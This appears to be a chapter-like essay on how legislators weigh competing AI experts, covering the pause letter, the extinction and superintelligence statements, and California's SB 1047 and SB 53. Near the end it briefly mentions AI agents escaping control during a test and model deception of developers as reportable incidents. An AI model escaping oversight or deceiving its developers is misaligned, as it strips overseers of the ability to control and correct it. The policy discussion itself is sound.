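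Hinton and LeCun both opposed the pause, so an aide could correctly list them together, but they disagreed about the danger. LeCun's objection was partly about how AI works, which he has studied for decades. Hinton's was that companies and governments wouldn't stop, and his research gives him little advantage over the aide in judging that. His prediction came true, since the letter had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*. That doesn't show that a pause would have been useless if companies had agreed to it.

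### One sentence about extinction

Two months later, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* asked for much less. It proposed no law and said only that the world should treat reducing the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority", alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, the centre confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, so the list is more reliable than one that anyone could join.

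The centre sorted the signatories into "AI Scientists" and "Other Notable Figures". The AI scientists are the obvious people to ask how AI might cause a catastrophe. But the statement also compares AI with other dangers, and some of the people best qualified to make that comparison are in the other group. They include Angela Kane, a former head of disarmament at the United Nations, and Christine Parthemore, who ran a centre on strategic weapons. Their signatures probably support the comparison more than those of another dozen machine learning professors would.

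LeCun had not signed the open letter when The New York Times reported on it in *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* (2023). Mobile World Live reported that he had recently said AI researchers' most common reaction to such "prophecies of doom" was "face palming". Katja Grace's survey later that year found that 38 per cent of researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10 per cent chance, so many of his colleagues took the risk seriously.

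Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) accepted that AI might raise the risk of extinction but denied that this risk was a global priority, because priorities should be urgent. They argued that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. They thought most signatories expected the danger to come later, in which case harms such as growing inequality should take priority. The challenge to the company heads is fair, but a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes many years. Some people inside the companies also now say that training should stop.

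The aide could do as Ng did and treat Hinton's and Bengio's signatures as a reason to investigate the claim without adopting it. In *Existential Risk?* (2023), Ng admitted that he could not see how AI could cause extinction, but he respected both researchers, so he arranged to talk to people who might be able to explain it.

### A prohibition with two conditions

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute made a stronger demand. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until two conditions hold: scientists broadly agree that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it.

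Bengio, Hinton and Stuart Russell signed. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) also lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and Prince Harry. This range of signatories is good evidence that the demand appeals across political lines, but most of these people know no more than the aide does about controlling an AI system. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter reports that researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed too.

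The heads of the leading American AI companies did not sign. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, says he invited all of them. He also says someone at a top company told him they would have signed if not for the effect on their career, so the aide should not assume that everyone who didn't sign disagrees.

Hinton's signature is surprising after what he said about slowing down. He may have changed his mind about what is feasible, or he may think it easier to forbid a future system than to halt work already under way. The aide would have to ask him, because people signed the same text with different policies in mind. Russell says it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", just a demand for adequate safety measures. The blogger thezvi signed to make opposition to superintelligence widely known, and thinks no detailed policy is needed yet (*New Statement Calls For Not Building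 Superintelligence For Now*). Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, signed and said that much work remained. In July 2026 he and five colleagues published a plan to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). They think people can delay it but not prevent it.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, thinks the missing details are the main problem. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate with Tegmark, he argues that a ban based on any legal definition of superintelligence would also forbid useful systems, such as one that had solved every open problem in mathematics and could write better software than any human. He also argues that researchers can't find out whether superintelligence is safe without building large parts of it, and that under a ban only a specially approved group could do that,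 which would give it a dangerous monopoly.

Tegmark replied that the law need not define superintelligence. Instead, companies would have to satisfy independent experts that a powerful system was safe enough, as drug companies do. He cited thalidomide, a morning sickness drug, which he said caused more than 100,000 American babies to be born without arms or legs. In fact it harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide, very few of them American, because a US regulator had refused to approve it without better evidence. The true story supports his argument better, but his mistake is a reason to check what AI researchers say about other fields.

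The two conditions sensibly leave scientists to judge safety and the public to decide whether it wants the technology. But the prohibition would begin without a scientific consensus that superintelligence is dangerous, and could end only with a consensus that it is safe. Putting the burden of proof on developers in this way is a judgement about values and needs to be justified. Tegmark overstates both public and expert opinion when he says that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence, and experts want to ban it". In the institute's poll, 5 per cent supported the status quo and 64 per cent wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The experts who signed may not represent experts in general.

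### Rival experts on SB 1047

California's legislators had to choose between the views of some of the same researchers in 2024, when state senator Scott Wiener proposed SB 1047. The final version of the bill mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, write a safety plan and be able to shut it down. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack doing $500 million of damage, and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. The bill also required yearly outside audits, protected whistleblowers and let the state's attorney general sue developers who broke the rules.

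Bengio, Hinton, Russell and the law professor Lawrence Lessig wrote to California's leaders in support of the bill. They believed the next generation of AI could pose severe risks, and called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. They stressed that it demanded little of companies, which would need no licence and would assess their own models.

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor whose collection of labelled images helped start the modern boom in AI, opposed the bill in an essay for *Fortune*. She argued that fear of being held responsible for other people's misuse would make developers too cautious. She also thought the shutdown requirement would discourage programmers from building on open models and hurt universities that depend on those models. Ng argued that governments should regulate harmful uses rather than the technology itself, pointing out that an electric motor can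 go into a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. LeCun, then at Meta, thought the bill would damage research to prevent a danger he considered imaginary.

| Question in dispute | Kind of question |
|---|---|
| Could the largest models soon help someone cause mass casualties? | Technical |
| Can developers detect this before release? | Technical |
| Would the bill drive away start-ups and reduce the supply of open models? | Economic |
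| How much innovation is worth giving up for protection against an uncertain disaster? | Values |
| Should developers answer for what other people do with their models? | Values, with some law and economics |

Hinton and LeCun were well placed to argue about the technical questions. None of the six AI researchers was an expert on how liability affects investment, though Li knew from experience which models a university laboratory uses. Her point about shutdowns depended partly on the wording of the bill. A legislator could learn by reading the final text that developers only had to be able to shut down the copies they controlled.

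Many politicians had to rely on somebody else for the rest. Nancy Pelosi, who represented San Francisco in Congress, called the bill well-intentioned but ill-informed, and cited Li as California's top AI academic. A supporter could just as easily cite Hinton. Politicians could not tell from credentials whether Li or Hinton was right, as Neil Levy would expect. Each side could also question the other's motives, because Li had founded an AI company and a safety organisation had helped sponsor the bill.

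### The veto and SB 53

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in risky settings and applied strict standards even to basic functions. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

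His point about smaller models is technical and may be right. On its own, though, it is a reason for a broader law. It supports a veto only if a partial law would make people careless. His complaint about risky settings is close to Ng's view that governments should regulate how AI is used.

Newsom asked Li and two other academics, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead an expert group. Li had campaigned against the bill, and neither of the other two had been a prominent supporter. The group's report of June 2025 took no position on particular bills, but it recommended more disclosure by companies, outside assessment of risks, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. It also noted that models had become considerably more capable since the veto. Because Li had opposed the bill, her support for these measures should impress a sceptical legislator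 more than Bengio's would, though she had never opposed all regulation.

Wiener used the report to shape a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk is unreasonable | No general ban |
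| Outside audits | Every year | Not required |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

A legislator could vote for SB 53 without deciding whether Hinton or LeCun was right about the danger, as long as she thought the public should know how companies plan to handle it. Most of SB 53 is process regulation, as that term is used in the dispute over evidence-based policy.

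A good expert report, much milder terms, Anthropic's endorsement, and advances in AI may all have helped SB 53 become law after SB 1047 was vetoed. With only one veto and one signature to compare, nobody can work out how much each mattered. The case does show that researchers who fought over liability could accept some of the same disclosure rules. It doesn't show that rival experts usually find such common ground, or that SB 53 was the better bill. SB 1047 never took effect, so we don't know what harm it would have prevented or caused.

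SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 and has given outsiders more to check. In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework promised for models with strong hacking abilities. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were only for models that could also act on their own for long periods. The group could make its accusation by reading published documents, but deciding whether the model had that autonomy took technical tests.

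The public has learned less about incidents. Companies report them confidentially to the state's Office of Emergency Services, whose first anonymised summary is not due until January 2027. The law also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model's deception of its developer counts only if the deception reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Lawyers could therefore argue about whether OpenAI had to report its agents' July escape, which began in a test. If legislators want to learn from such events, they may need to widen the definitions.

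### What lawmakers know, and who tells them

Lawmakers now use researchers' testimony in at least two ways. SB 53's opening findings draw on the expert group's report, and the law requires companies to produce more evidence. Senator Sanders's data centre bill opens by citing leading experts' warnings as a reason for a halt.

Some lawmakers have also signed the statements that other lawmakers cite. Representative Ted Lieu signed the statement on extinction. Representative Don Beyer signed the statement on superintelligence, saying that policymakers must consider the danger "raised by these leading thinkers". He was open about relying on the other signatories, so an aide who treats his signature as further evidence of the danger counts their judgment twice.

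Local politicians are often in a weaker position because they have fewer staff. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023. Fifty-two per cent said they would not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI in their jobs, and 30 per cent said they would. The surveys did not include state legislators, who voted on California's bills, and the answers are now more than three years old.

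These officials wanted rules even though they felt uninformed. Between the two surveys, a period in which OpenAI released ChatGPT, the share who thought the government should regulate AI rose from 56 to 74 per cent overall and from 43 to 68 per cent among Republicans. Democrats and Republicans expected mostly similar effects from AI but differed more about policy, so much of their disagreement might remain even if they were better briefed on the technology. Most of the officials (57 per cent) thought they were unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years, which may explain why some had not prepared.

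To learn about the most advanced models, officials usually have to ask the companies that build them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, von Knebel argues that this risks regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Even without bribes or promises of jobs, officials may come to see company engineers as colleagues and defer to their status. Companies can also overwhelm a regulator with complicated documents or show it only favourable evidence, and a regulator without its own experts may not notice what is missing.

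SB 53 leaves the state largely dependent on AI companies for information about risk, because they write their own frameworks and assess their own risks. The yearly audits in SB 1047 would have given the state a second source, although auditors whom the companies choose and pay may be reluctant to criticise them. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is therefore hard to interpret. The company may have thought the law was good for the public, or it may have liked that the law required little more than it was already doing.

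Panels of outside experts are a cheap alternative, but companies can dominate them too. Only four of the 52 members of the European Union's expert group on AI were ethicists, and one participant complained of "extreme industrial weight". The group dropped its proposed absolute limits on autonomous weapons and the surveillance of citizens because industry representatives wanted a "positive vision". Governments need what companies know, so von Knebel does not conclude that they should avoid companies, but they also need their own technical staff who can question what companies tell them. Some studies have found that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tough on them, so the prospect of a later job in industry need not make officials lenient.

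Peru's telecommunications and energy regulators publish a table of the comments they receive on each proposed rule and explain why they accepted or rejected each one. The aide could suggest that her boss's committee do the same with testimony on the Sanders–Casar bill. If the committee accepted a researcher's test results but rejected their views on China, it would have to explain why. Voters could also see whose testimony each part of the bill relied on.
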